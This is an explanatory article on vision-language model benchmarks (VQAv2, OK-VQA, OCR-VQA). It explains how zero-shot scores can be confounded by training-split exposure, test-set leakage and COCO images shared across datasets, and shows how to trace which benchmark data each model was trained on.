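# Vision-language models trained on benchmark training splits: VQAv2, OK-VQA, OCR-VQA and the fairness of zero-shot comparisons

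## What VQAv2, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA test, and what "zero-shot" means

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question, asked in everyday language, about a picture. VQAv2, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA are benchmarks for this task, which means they are public collections of images, questions and reference answers used to measure progress. A benchmark usually has three splits: a training split to learn from, a validation split for checking a system during development, and a test split for the final score. Many of the systems tested on these benchmarks are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Some developers train their model on a benchmark's training split before scoring it on the test split, and others leave the benchmark out of training. Both kinds of score appear side by side in tables, sometimes all under the label "zero-shot", which loosely means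 that the model was not trained on the benchmark.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of score in one table. The smaller version of the paper's model, LLaVA-1.5, has a language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and scored 78.5 on VQAv2. IDEFICS, a model with 80 billion, scored 60.0. Only LLaVA-1.5 had trained on VQAv2 questions. An asterisk beside the 78.5 shows that the model saw the dataset's training images or annotations during training. Without it, a reader might conclude that a small model understands photographs far better than one more than ten times its size. That may be partly true, since the two models also differ in image resolution, image encoder and much else, but the two scores aren't enough to tell.

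LLaVA-1.5 is old, but researchers still work with it. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter version because its training data are public and its training is fully reproducible.

### The three datasets

VQAv2 builds on an earlier dataset that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues introduced in *VQA* (2015). They took photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, and asked crowd workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any human could answer by looking at the picture. They collected three questions per photograph, and ten other workers answered each one with a brief phrase. A typical question is "How many slices of pizza are there?"

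Many of these questions can be guessed without looking at the picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and that always saying "yes" to questions starting with "Do you see a" scored 87%. They built VQAv2 to make guessing harder. For each question, a worker looked at 24 similar photographs and tried to pick one where the same question made sense but had a different answer, and ten new workers then answered the question for the new picture. This only partly worked, because workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the most common answer was still the same. A model given only the question, with no picture, still scored 43% on the new validation split after training on the new training split, while always answering "yes"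 scored 24%. So a model can learn a fair amount from the training split about which answers people tend to give, even without seeing the pictures.

OK-VQA (the "OK" stands for "outside knowledge") also uses COCO photographs, but its questions need facts that are not in the picture. *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a teddy bear with the question "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" The answer is Teddy Roosevelt. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and five others answered each one. From 86,700 questions, Marino and colleagues kept the 34,921 that required outside knowledge. They then dropped questions on which no two annotators agreed and removed some of those with the most frequent answers, which left 14,055.

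The pictures in OCR-VQA are book covers, and most of the questions require reading them ("OCR" is optical character recognition, the reading of printed text by computer). In *OCR-VQA*, Mishra, Shekhar and colleagues started from an existing collection of covers labelled with title, author and genre. They wrote template questions about title, author, genre, year and edition, and had people paraphrase the templates for variety. The answers come from the books' catalogue data rather than from annotators. A typical question is "Who is the author of this book?", and for a cover of *Vermont Beautiful* the answer is Wallace Nutting.

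The table below gives the size of each split. VQAv2's question counts come from the VQA download page, and its image counts come from release notes on GitHub. OCR-VQA's image counts come from a copy of the dataset described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "OCR-VQA"*. That copy has 23 fewer book covers than the 207,572 that Mishra and colleagues report.

| | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | OCR-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
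| Training questions | 443,757 | 9,009 | about 800,000 |
| Validation questions | 214,354 | none | about 100,000 |
| Test questions | 447,793 | 5,046 | about 100,000 |
| Images (training / validation / test) | 82,783 / 40,504 / 81,434 | 14,031 in all | 166,022 / 20,731 / 20,796 |
| Reference answers per question | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Test answers public? | no | yes | yes |

The organisers of VQAv2 publish answers for the training and validation splits only. To get a test score, a team uploads its model's answers to a server, which marks them. The organisers also divide the test split into parts, including test-dev for experiments and test-standard for the scores they want papers to report. Test-dev has 107,394 questions, according to a dataset card on Hugging Face. Some papers report test-dev scores instead, such as the 60.0 for IDEFICS.

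Anyone can download the OK-VQA test answers, and their file name makes them easy to mistake for validation data. Marino and colleagues built the test split from COCO's validation photographs, so the answer file has "val2014" in its name, and Hugging Face's *OK-VQA loading script* labels the split "validation". A team that adds every "validation" split to its training data, which is common enough with other datasets, would therefore train on the OK-VQA test set. The Hugging Face copy of OCR-VQA also has a field for answers in all three of its splits.

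### How an answer earns points

People describe the same thing in different words, so VQAv2 gives credit according to how many of the ten annotators gave the same answer as the model. If *n* annotators gave it, the answer earns

accuracy = min(*n*/3, 1).

Three matching annotators would be enough for full marks under this formula alone. However, the official scoring, described in VQA's *Results Format Overview*, applies the formula to each of the ten possible subsets of nine annotators and averages the results. A human annotator's answer can only be compared with the nine others, so the organisers also score machines against nine to make the comparison fair to people.

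Suppose two of the ten annotators said "tan" and the model's answer is also "tan". The metric leaves out each annotator in turn and averages the scores from the ten resulting subsets. Eight subsets contain both "tan" annotators, so the answer scores 2/3 on each. The other two contain only one, so it scores 1/3 on each. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.60. By the same arithmetic, one matching annotator gives 0.30, three give 0.90, and four or more give 1.

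OK-VQA uses this metric too, but it has only five answers per question, so each one is counted twice. Under the averaged rule, an answer then scores 0.60 if it matches one annotator and gets full credit if it matches two. Marino and colleagues also reduce words to their stems, so that "ski" and "skiing" count as the same answer. Release notes from the Allen Institute for AI describe a later version, 1.1, with the same questions and images but a better stemming method. The same model may therefore score slightly differently on the two versions.

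OCR-VQA has one reference answer per question and gives no partial credit. Mishra and colleagues simply report "accuracy". For a model that writes free text, evaluators usually take this to mean exact match, with 1 point if the output is the same string as the reference and 0 otherwise. The catalogue lists the genre of *Vermont Beautiful* as "Travel", so a model that answers "travel guide" scores 0 even though its answer is essentially right.

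The VQA metric is strict about form as well. The scoring software converts answers to lower case, turns number words into digits, removes articles and most punctuation, and then looks for an exact match. "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" scores zero if the annotators wrote "yellow". Much of what a model can learn from a benchmark's training questions therefore has little to do with vision, such as how long an answer should be and which of several reasonable words the annotators prefer.

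### How developers build a vision-language model

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Alibaba's Qwen-VL (Bai, Bai and colleagues, *Qwen-VL*, 2023) has an encoder with 1.9 billion parameters, a language model with 7.7 billion and a connector with only 0.08 billion. The encoder and the language model are normally already trained, but they must be taught to work together. This usually starts with pretraining on captions, in which the model is given a picture and learns to predict the text that accompanies it. Qwen-VL's pretraining used 1.4 billion pairs of images and text, mostly from the web. The model is then trained on many tasks written as instructions with answers, which is called instruction tuning.

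Benchmark questions typically enter training during instruction tuning. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), the first LLaVA was instead tuned on 150,000 synthetic examples, and LLaVA-1.5 added question-answering data from academic datasets. The first LLaVA chatted well, but it did badly on benchmarks that require one-word answers and tended to say "yes" to yes/no questions. So Liu and colleagues added VQAv2, OK-VQA, OCR-VQA and several other datasets to the tuning mixture, and gave the questions an extra sentence asking for a single word or phrase.

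The name of a training stage, however, doesn't reliably indicate what data the model saw. Qwen-VL has an extra stage between captions and instruction tuning, which Bai and colleagues call "multi-task pre-training". It includes 3.6 million question-answering samples, from VQAv2 and OCR-VQA among others, so the "pretrained" Qwen-VL has seen more than captions.

### Four senses of "zero-shot"

A "shot" is a worked example that the tester puts into the prompt before the real question. In its loosest sense, "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no worked examples, whatever the model was trained on. *OBELICS* (2023), the paper that introduced IDEFICS, counts shots this way and gives the model's VQAv2 score as 60.0 with no examples, 63.6 with four and 65.9 with 32. Qwen-VL's VQAv2 result is zero-shot only in this sense, because the prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:", but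 the training data included VQAv2. Bai and colleagues report a score of 79.5 for their model, while Liu and colleagues list it as 78.8.

Bai and colleagues do not call their VQAv2 score zero-shot. Their table has "(0-shot)" above the columns for ScienceQA and VizWiz, two other question-answering datasets, but not above VQAv2. The label is also missing above OK-VQA, which is not in their list of training datasets, so a missing label does not prove that a model trained on the dataset.

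More often, "zero-shot" means that the model was not trained on the dataset in question. For example, Liu and colleagues test the "zero-shot generalization" of LLaVA-1.5 on VizWiz, a dataset of questions that visually impaired people asked about pictures. LLaVA-1.5's tuning mixture does not include VizWiz, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 50.0. Researchers call a dataset held-out if no part of it went into training, as with VizWiz here, and held-in if its training split did, as with VQAv2. When a paper says only "zero-shot", the most useful reading is that the model had no training on the dataset and no worked examples in the prompt, which combines this sense with the loose one.

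Even on this reading, zero-shot models can differ in how much they have trained on similar tasks. IDEFICS scored 36.0 on VizWiz, also without training on it. Both scores are zero-shot, but LLaVA-1.5 was much better prepared for VizWiz's questions because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of short questions about pictures from other datasets, and IDEFICS had not.

A stricter sense of "zero-shot" excludes any training on visual question answering datasets, and IDEFICS meets it. *OBELICS* describes the IDEFICS training mixture as image-text pairs, captioning datasets and web documents in which text and images alternate. The model scored 60.0 on VQAv2 without training on any question-answering dataset.

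In the strictest sense, zero-shot means that a model has had no training on the task in any form. Web documents can contain questions about a picture with the answers underneath, so IDEFICS may have had some incidental training on the task. LLaVA came closer to this sense after caption pretraining and before instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues asked that version what colour a man's shirt was, and call the results zero-shot. It answered in a full sentence, and answered "Yellow" when they added a request for a single word or phrase. They offer this as an illustration and give no benchmark score. Even here, the language model had already been trained on many text questions, so only being asked about an image was new. To test this sense, researchers use a held-out task, which means keeping a whole kind of task, with all its datasets, out of training.

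### Exposure and leakage

A model has training-split exposure if its developers trained it on a benchmark's training questions but not on its test questions. Such a model, or its score, is "exposed". Test-set leakage means that the model's training data included the questions, answers or images it is scored on.

Leakage makes a score unreliable for nearly any purpose, because the model may be recalling answers. VQAv2's test answers are kept on a server, so a developer can hardly train on them by accident, but the test answers for OK-VQA and OCR-VQA can be downloaded. Images can also leak without their answers. VQAv2 and OK-VQA draw on the same COCO photographs, so a picture from one dataset's test set may appear in the other's training data.

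Training a model on a benchmark's training split breaks no rule. Goyal, Marino, Mishra and their colleagues published training splits for these benchmarks so that people would train on them, and the main systems they tested had all learned from the training questions. The organisers of the VQA (2017) challenge withheld the test answers, limited each team to five submissions on the full test, and kept one part of the test secret to catch overfitting. They also asked teams to declare "any and all external data used for training", which meant data from outside the benchmark, since everyone trained on the benchmark's own training questions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, still describes OK-VQA as a dataset for both training and evaluation.

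Training on a benchmark's training split often improves the model, too. When Liu and colleagues added VQAv2 to the first LLaVA's training data, its score on MME, a separate test of yes/no questions, rose from 809.6 to 1,197.0. Developers shouldn't give up such gains just to keep a results table simple.

Comparing an exposed score with a zero-shot one favours the exposed model. VQAv2's test questions are in-distribution for a model that trained on its training questions, which means that both sets come from the same source and procedure. The photographs are of the same kind, the workers had the same instructions, and the same answers are common, so an exposed model has had the chance to learn all of that. A model new to the dataset has to guess what the annotators wanted, and it loses points when it guesses wrong, even if it understood the picture. In OK-VQA, the 2,000 most common answers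 cover 88.5% of the test set, so it helps to know roughly what they are. In OCR-VQA, a model can learn the catalogue's 32 genre names from the training covers, but it still has to read the author's name off a cover it has never seen.

LLaVA-1.5's 78.5 should therefore be compared with Qwen-VL's 79.5, since both models trained on VQAv2. A fairer comparison for IDEFICS's 60.0 is Flamingo's 56.3, since the two models are the same size and trained on similar mixtures of web documents and image-text pairs.

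## Finding out which benchmark data a model was trained on

To compare scores fairly, a reader has to know which benchmark data each model's developers used. For research models this information is often public, but it rarely sits in one place. Part of it may be in a table, part in an appendix, and the rest in the paper on an earlier model or in the description of a dataset collection. The search starts from the exact checkpoint behind the score, a checkpoint being a saved version of a model's parameters. Developers often release several checkpoints under nearly the same name, with different training data. From there, the steps are:

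1. Read the data table for every training stage, including any in the appendices.
2. Find the checkpoints that the model started from, and read their data tables too.
3. Open each instruction collection that the developers used, and list the datasets inside it. (These collections bring many datasets into one format for instruction tuning.)
4. For each benchmark, record whether the developers used the training split, the validation split or both.
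5. Write "unknown" where the developers give no information.

If the developers name their question-answering datasets and the benchmark isn't among them, "not listed" is a fair entry. If they give only a total or a vague description such as "academic datasets", the entry should be "unknown". A plain "no" requires a statement from the developers that they didn't train on the benchmark, or a list of training data complete enough to rule it out.

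### Four models from 2023

LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 all date from 2023 and are no longer current, but their papers are detailed enough to show how the procedure works.

LLaVA-1.5 is the easiest of these models to check. Its developers trained it on 558,000 image-text pairs, then tuned it on a mixture of 665,000 examples. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues list 83,000 examples from VQAv2, 9,000 from OK-VQA, 80,000 from OCR-VQA and 72,000 from GQA, which tests scene understanding and reasoning. The rest includes the first LLaVA's synthetic data, image captions, descriptions of image regions and text-only conversations.

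These figures count conversations, not questions, because Liu and colleagues merged all the questions about one image into a single conversation. VQAv2's training split has 82,783 images, which rounds to the table's 83,000, so the model probably saw all 443,757 training questions, more than five times the number in the table. The match also indicates that the model was trained on the training split alone, because adding the validation images would have brought the count to about 123,000. OK-VQA has almost exactly one question per image, so its 9,000 conversations fit the 9,009 training questions.

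It is less clear which split of OCR-VQA Liu and colleagues used. They sampled 80,000 conversations, or roughly 385,000 questions at almost five per book cover. Because the sample size is a round number, it doesn't indicate the split, and they don't name one in the appendix.

The number of entries listed for a dataset can also be higher than the number of distinct questions. A-OKVQA, a successor to OK-VQA, has about 17,000 training questions but 66,000 entries in the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, because Liu and colleagues included each question once for every answer option.

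The training stages matter more for Qwen-VL. The first included 600,000 captions from COCO but, as Bai and colleagues note, no question-answering data. The second added GQA, VQAv2 and OCR-VQA. For this stage, there are six question-answering datasets in the text and nine in the table, so it helps to check both. According to an appendix, the developers also used COCO photographs as backgrounds for synthetic images that trained the model to read text.

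OK-VQA isn't listed for any stage of Qwen-VL's training, so the model's score of 58.6 on it may be a held-out result, although the model was trained on millions of questions from other datasets. It's less clear whether Qwen-VL-Chat, the conversational version, was trained on OK-VQA. Bai and colleagues tuned it on another 350,000 examples, which they describe as mainly captions and machine-generated dialogue, without listing the datasets. OK-VQA is therefore "not listed" for Qwen-VL and "unknown" for Qwen-VL-Chat. They also don't name the splits they used, so readers can't rule out that validation questions were used in training.

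In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) are the most explicit about their training data. They mark VQAv2, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA as held-in and GQA as held-out, and state that they tuned the model on the training sets of the held-in datasets.

Even a list this clear doesn't show how often the model saw each dataset. LLaVA-1.5 went through its mixture once, but Dai and colleagues sampled theirs unevenly. They drew an example from dataset *d* with probability

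*p<sub>d</sub>* = √*S<sub>d</sub>* / Σ√*S<sub>i</sub>*,

where *S<sub>d</sub>* is the number of training examples in that dataset and the sum runs over all the datasets. The square root keeps large datasets from crowding out small ones. OCR-VQA has about 89 times as many training questions as OK-VQA, but under this rule the model would draw only about nine times as many examples from it. A typical OK-VQA question would then come up about nine times as often as a typical OCR-VQA question. Dai and colleagues also raised OK-VQA's weight by hand, which widened the gap.

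Besides training the model to answer questions, they used some annotations to train it to write the question when given an image and an answer. They adapted this task from the question-answering datasets, so it is another form of training on the same material.

InstructBLIP started from BLIP-2, which Li, Li and colleagues (2023) pretrained on 129 million captioned images. Of these, 115 million came from LAION400M, a web collection, and the others included images from COCO and Visual Genome, a set of densely annotated photographs. This stage included no benchmark questions, so the pretrained BLIP-2 is not exposed to any of the three benchmarks, although it was trained on photographs from COCO, the source of VQAv2's and OK-VQA's images.

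The same paper also describes a BLIP-2 that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the training and validation splits of VQAv2, with extra questions from Visual Genome. The pretrained model scored 65.0 on VQAv2, and the best fine-tuned one scored 82.2. Dai and colleagues later fine-tuned BLIP-2 on OK-VQA and on OCR-VQA. BLIP-2 therefore exists both with and without training on each of the three benchmarks, and a reader can't tell from the name alone which version produced a score.

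Even careful researchers can mix up checkpoints. Liu and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both list the 65.0 under BLIP-2 with the language model Vicuna-13B, but the BLIP-2 paper reports that score for a version with a different language model, FlanT5-XXL. The original release had no Vicuna version, so Dai and colleagues had to train one themselves. This apparent labelling slip doesn't affect a check for exposure, because both versions were trained only on captions, but confusing a pretrained checkpoint with a fine-tuned one would be a serious error.

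The table below shows the result of the search. "Training" means the training split only.

| Checkpoint | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | OCR-VQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | training | training | yes, split unknown | training |
| Qwen-VL | yes, split unknown | not listed | yes, split unknown | yes, split unknown |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | yes, through Qwen-VL | unknown | yes, through Qwen-VL | yes, through Qwen-VL |
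| InstructBLIP | training | training | training | no |
| BLIP-2, pretrained | no | no | no | no |
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on VQAv2 | training and validation | not listed | not listed | not listed |

### How models inherit exposure

Readers can easily miss benchmark exposure that a model inherits from an earlier checkpoint. Qwen-VL-Chat is a fine-tuned version of Qwen-VL, which had already been trained on VQAv2. The description of the chat model's 350,000 tuning examples doesn't mention VQAv2, so someone who read only that might call its VQAv2 score zero-shot. Chat tuning changed the score only slightly, from 79.5 to 78.2. Likewise, any model fine-tuned from LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP has already been exposed to all three benchmarks, whatever the new data contain.

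The language model inside a vision-language model is also a checkpoint with its own training data. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) found signs that several language models had been trained on text from a visual benchmark before they were connected to an image encoder. Developers seldom publish the full text data of a language model, so this part of the search is often inconclusive.

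A collection's name can hide exposure to benchmark data because it stands for many datasets. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 public sources into 185 subsets with 24 million samples. It mentions The Cauldron, Cambrian-1 and LLaVA-OneVision as similar earlier efforts, and notes that the developers of Eagle2 and PerceptionLM each report using around 200 datasets. If a paper names only the collection, the reader has to check its contents for VQAv2, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA.

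The names of the parts may also have changed. Wiedmann and colleagues found three versions of AI2D, a dataset of questions about scientific diagrams, and merged them into a FineVision subset called "ai2d_merged". *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a model trained in its last stage on FineVision and 22 million of its developers' own instruction examples. The paper reports scores of 84.2 and 94.1 on two versions of the AI2D test for the model with 8 billion parameters. Because FineVision contains "ai2d_merged", the model had almost certainly trained on AI2D data. A reader would have to check the subset itself to find out which split was used.

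Decontamination doesn't remove this kind of exposure. Wiedmann and colleagues compared FineVision's images with the test images of 66 benchmarks and flagged close matches. They tested the effect of removing the flagged images but kept them in the released collection, because a similar image is not proof of contamination. Removing every match would still have left most of a benchmark's training questions in place, since the filter was designed to catch only test images.

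Exposure is even harder to spot when someone has rewritten the data. GPT-4, given only text, generated the first LLaVA's tuning examples by turning COCO's captions and object positions into conversations. These examples reuse COCO photographs but no VQAv2 questions, so the possible problem is images shared with VQAv2, not exposure to its training split.

Liu and colleagues also describe other researchers using the same method to turn question-answering datasets into conversations. These conversations still contain the original questions and answers in new words, so a model trained on them should count as exposed, even if it learns less about how short an answer should be. The same applies when a developer keeps a benchmark's questions and has another model write new answers.

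FineVision contains milder rewriting. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the wording of questions, grouped questions about the same image into one conversation, and added explanations to multiple-choice answers. They also turned some annotations into questions. For example, "cat left of dog" became a yes/no question. A search of the collection for the exact text of a benchmark question could easily miss it, so tracing each subset back to its source is safer.

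### Why one team read the reports by hand

Song and colleagues went through the technical reports of eight vision-language models by hand to find out how much the models' training data overlapped with three benchmarks: ScienceQA, which has multiple-choice science questions, and the captioning datasets COCO Caption and NoCaps. They did this because they had concluded that counting the shared examples was impractical. Many developers name their data sources without releasing the complete training data. Even with the complete data, automatic matching would be difficult because the benchmark examples include images and developers may have altered the examples before training.

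Their table has one column for pretraining data and another for later tuning data. VQAv2 appears in the tuning column for LLaVA-1.5 and VILA, but in the pretraining column for Yi-VL, so a reader who checked only Yi-VL's tuning data would miss it. The tuning column for Phi-3-Vision and Qwen-VL-Chat is marked "Not yet released".

The table is a useful starting point, but it can't replace the original papers. Its entry for Qwen-VL-Chat lists COCO captions but not VQAv2, although Bai and colleagues list VQAv2 in their second training stage. The captions were enough for Song and colleagues, who were looking for overlap with other benchmarks. But someone who took the table as a complete record would wrongly conclude that Qwen-VL-Chat had not trained on VQAv2.

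Some of the overlaps are also quite speculative. Song and colleagues list a "potential overlap" between Idefics2's training data and COCO because the training data include SBU Captions, whose images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as COCO's do. Their label is fair, but two collections from the same large website may share few images or none.

Song and colleagues use "contamination" to mean training on either a benchmark's training data or its test data. A model they describe as contaminated may therefore have been trained on the training split but not on any test data.

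### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

How far the procedure gets now depends mostly on how open the developers are. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* is at the open end, since its developers released their datasets, training code and checkpoints. The paper lists eight general image or web collections as the sources of the 85 million images used in the middle training stage, and the developers used a captioning model to write new captions for them. It divides the 22 million instruction examples into seven categories, including "General VQA" and "OCR". These categories are too broad to show whether VQAv2 or OCR-VQA is included, but anyone can download the data and check.

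The Allen Institute for AI released both weights and data for *Molmo2* (2026), a family of models that also handles video. Its developers thank annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, for data that were "crucial" to the project. The training mixture may also include older benchmarks, so here too the reader has to check the data before recording that the model wasn't trained on them.

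The benchmarks have changed along with the models. The LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 paper compares its model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on 27 scores, which don't include VQAv2, OK-VQA or OCR-VQA. They do include ChartQA, DocVQA and AI2D, and the first Qwen-VL was trained on data from all three in 2023. Readers of such comparisons should therefore run the same check on the newer benchmarks, for both models.

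Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, but they don't come with a list of the training data, which may stay private. When Bai and colleagues released Qwen-VL in 2023, 220 million of its image-text pairs were in-house data, and they didn't itemise the chat examples. For Qwen-VL, Qwen3-VL and later open-weight models, the rule is to record each dataset that the technical report names, trace any earlier checkpoints and collections, and write "unknown" for the rest.

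Closed models are even harder to check. According to *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*, the best-performing models are still proprietary, and neither their training data nor their source code is public. Every cell in the table for such a model would be "unknown", which does not mean "no". The training splits of VQAv2, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA are free to download and useful for training, so it would be unsurprising if a closed model had seen them. Unless the developer says the model was not trained on these datasets, nobody can safely call its scores on them zero-shot in that sense. The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour for signs of exposure.

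## Checking for shared images and for training on validation data

A model trained only on training splits can still have seen the images it is tested on. Benchmarks can share photographs but split them differently, so a training image in one may be a test image in another. Developers also sometimes train on validation questions that other people later use as a test. To detect either problem from a list of training datasets, a reader also needs to know where each dataset's images came from and which splits the developers used.

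### COCO's two divisions

COCO's organisers divided their 123,287 labelled photographs into training and validation splits in 2014, then divided them again in 2017, moving most of the validation photographs into training. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) note in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* that the 2017 training split includes the 2014 validation split. Going by the split sizes, at least 35,504 of the 40,504 validation photographs (88%) moved.

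| COCO split | Photographs | Where the benchmarks use them |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 training | 82,783 | VQAv2 training, OK-VQA training |
| 2014 validation | 40,504 | VQAv2 validation, OK-VQA test |
| 2015 test | 81,434 | VQAv2 test |
| 2017 training | 118,287 | includes most OK-VQA test photographs |
| 2017 validation | 5,000 | |

VQAv2 uses the 2014 splits exactly, and Marino and colleagues took OK-VQA's test photographs from the 2014 validation split. Every OK-VQA test photograph is therefore also in VQAv2's validation split, and roughly 88% of the OK-VQA test photographs should be in the 2017 training split.

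Developers can train a model on OK-VQA's test photographs without using any OK-VQA questions. One way is to add VQAv2's validation split to the training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a BLIP-2 checkpoint on VQAv2's training and validation splits, so it was trained on all of OK-VQA's test photographs, although OK-VQA isn't among its listed fine-tuning data. The other way is to use captions or other annotations from COCO's 2017 training split. Wiedmann and colleagues list 118,287 images for the "coco_colors" subset of the FineVision collection, exactly the number in the 2017 training split. A model trained on FineVision has therefore almost certainly been trained on most of OK-VQA's test photographs too.

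Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Plug-and-Play VQA*. Their system answers questions without any training on visual question answering. A captioning model, BLIP, describes the parts of the picture that are relevant to the question, and a language model trained only on text answers from those descriptions. The public version of BLIP had been fine-tuned on COCO's 2017 training captions, which overlap with VQAv2 and OK-VQA, so Tiong and colleagues fine-tuned their own version on the 2014 training captions.

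One of their experiments gives a rough estimate of how much memorised captions could have raised the scores. With five ordinary machine-written captions per picture, the system scored 53.5 on VQAv2 and 26.6 on OK-VQA. With five of COCO's human-written captions, it scored 56.9 and 28.1. So if a captioning model had memorised the human captions for every test photograph, and the system used five captions, the gain might have been around 3.4 points on VQAv2 and 1.5 on OK-VQA. The full system used 100 captions aimed at the question and scored 62.1 and 34.1, so it had less to gain from human captions.

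The precaution may not have kept out every test photograph. BLIP had already been pretrained on 129 million image-text pairs. BLIP-2's pretraining set is the same size and contains COCO images. If the two sets are the same, BLIP's pretraining may have included some of the test photographs.

This kind of overlap is easy to check for when the training data are public. COCO gives a photograph the same ID number in both divisions, even though the file names differ, so a short script can compare the IDs in the training data with those in OK-VQA's test file. Comparing file names or folder names doesn't work, because an OK-VQA test photograph can be in a folder called "train2017".

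### Training on the validation split

Teams that submit answers to VQAv2's test server have good reason to train on the validation split as well, because it adds 214,354 questions and the server scores the model on different ones. Ramos and colleagues describe adding validation data as common practice with COCO too. The resulting test score comes from a model exposed to the benchmark's own data, but it is still a sound measure of how well the model answers new questions of the same kind.

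Someone else who downloads the model may score it on the validation split because the answers are public and nothing needs to be uploaded. But the model has already trained on those exact questions, images and answers, so the score suffers from test-set leakage even though nobody trained on the test split.

Evaluation software can make this mistake easy. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that runs many models on more than 50 tasks with a single command. It lists VQAv2 under its validation split, with all 214,354 questions. Running such a task on a model trained on both the training and validation splits gives a plausible score and no warning. The list also has OK-VQA's 5,046 questions under "val", a misleading name because they are the test set. Older papers give researchers another reason to use validation scores. Tiong and colleagues reported results on VQAv2's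 validation split as well as on test-dev because some earlier work had used only the validation split.

If a paper doesn't name the splits, the number of questions or images may give them away, as it did for LLaVA-1.5:

| VQAv2 data used | Questions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 443,757 | 82,783 |
| Training and validation | 658,111 | 123,287 |

For example, Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *12-in-1*, trained a single model on 12 datasets of images and text. They list 655,111 training samples for VQAv2, exactly 3,000 fewer than the training and validation splits combined. They probably trained on both splits and held back 3,000 questions to monitor progress. This doesn't invalidate their VQAv2 scores, which come from test-dev, but a validation score for the same model would be nearly worthless.

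Where the splits remain unknown, as they do for Qwen-VL, test-dev is the safer choice, because its answers aren't public.

### How much the datasets overlap

Lu and colleagues trained on all 12 datasets together, so they had to deal with images that the datasets shared. For each dataset, they calculated the percentage of its test images that appeared in the training or validation images of each of the others. The table below shows some of the results. In COCO retrieval, the model finds the picture that fits a caption. In RefCOCO+, it finds the object that a phrase describes. In Visual7W, it points to the part of the picture that answers a question, and in NLVR2, it judges whether a statement about two pictures is true.

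| Test images from | Also in VQAv2 | Also in Visual Genome questions | Also in GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GQA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| COCO retrieval | 100% | 43% | 33% |
| RefCOCO+ | 100% | 38% | 27% |
| Visual7W | 50% | 100% | 79% |
| NLVR2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

VQAv2's test images don't have this kind of overlap, because the other datasets' training splits don't include COCO's 2015 test photographs. However, Ramos and colleagues found that about 1.4% of the images in COCO's test splits have near-identical pictures elsewhere in COCO.

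The Visual Genome column matters for many newer models. Many of Visual Genome's photographs come from COCO, including validation photographs, and GQA uses Visual Genome's photographs. A model trained on GQA may therefore have seen COCO validation photographs even if its developers kept to the training splits of VQAv2 and OK-VQA.

This probably helps to explain a result from Zhang and colleagues, who compared more than 20 benchmarks with the training data of LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5. They found overlap for 46.21% of VQAv2's validation images and attributed it to VQAv2 being part of the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because VQAv2's training and validation splits contain different photographs. LLaVA-NeXT's data also include GQA, which by Lu and colleagues' figures would bring in about a third of COCO's validation photographs.

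The matching method may account for much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues converted each image into a sequence of 32 tokens (units from a fixed vocabulary). They counted a test image as overlapping if eight tokens in a row, roughly a quarter of the picture, also occurred in a training image. Different photographs of similar scenes could therefore count as overlapping. The 46.21% is best read as a reason to check further, not as the share of validation images the model has seen.

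If the GQA explanation is right, it also applies to LLaVA-1.5, which trained on GQA too. Perhaps three in ten of OK-VQA's test photographs were among its training images. The OK-VQA questions and answers for those photographs were not in its training data, so this is a much milder problem than training on the test set.

The same analysis found text overlap for only 2.90% of VQAv2's validation questions, even though LLaVA-NeXT had trained on VQAv2's training questions. This low figure isn't reassuring, because Zhang and colleagues searched for runs of eight words and ignored any run that occurred more than ten times in the training data. "How many slices of pizza are there?" has only seven words, so it could not match on its own.

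### What removing shared images cost

To remove the overlap, Lu and colleagues collected the test images of all 12 datasets and deleted them from every training and validation set. They left the test sets unchanged so that scores would stay comparable with earlier work. On average, this removed about 11% of each dataset's training data. VQAv2 lost a fifth of its images because other datasets use them for testing.

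They then trained a separate model for each dataset, once on the full data and once on the cleaned data.

| Dataset | Training samples, full | Training samples, cleaned | Score, full | Score, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 655,111 | 542,104 | 71.82 | 71.24 |
| GQA | 1,072,062 | 962,928 | 58.19 | 59.09 |
| RefCOCO+ | 120,191 | 95,852 | 71.11 | 69.47 |
| NLVR2 | 86,373 | 86,373 | 74.25 | 74.25 |
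| Average of all 12 | | | 67.25 | 67.03 |

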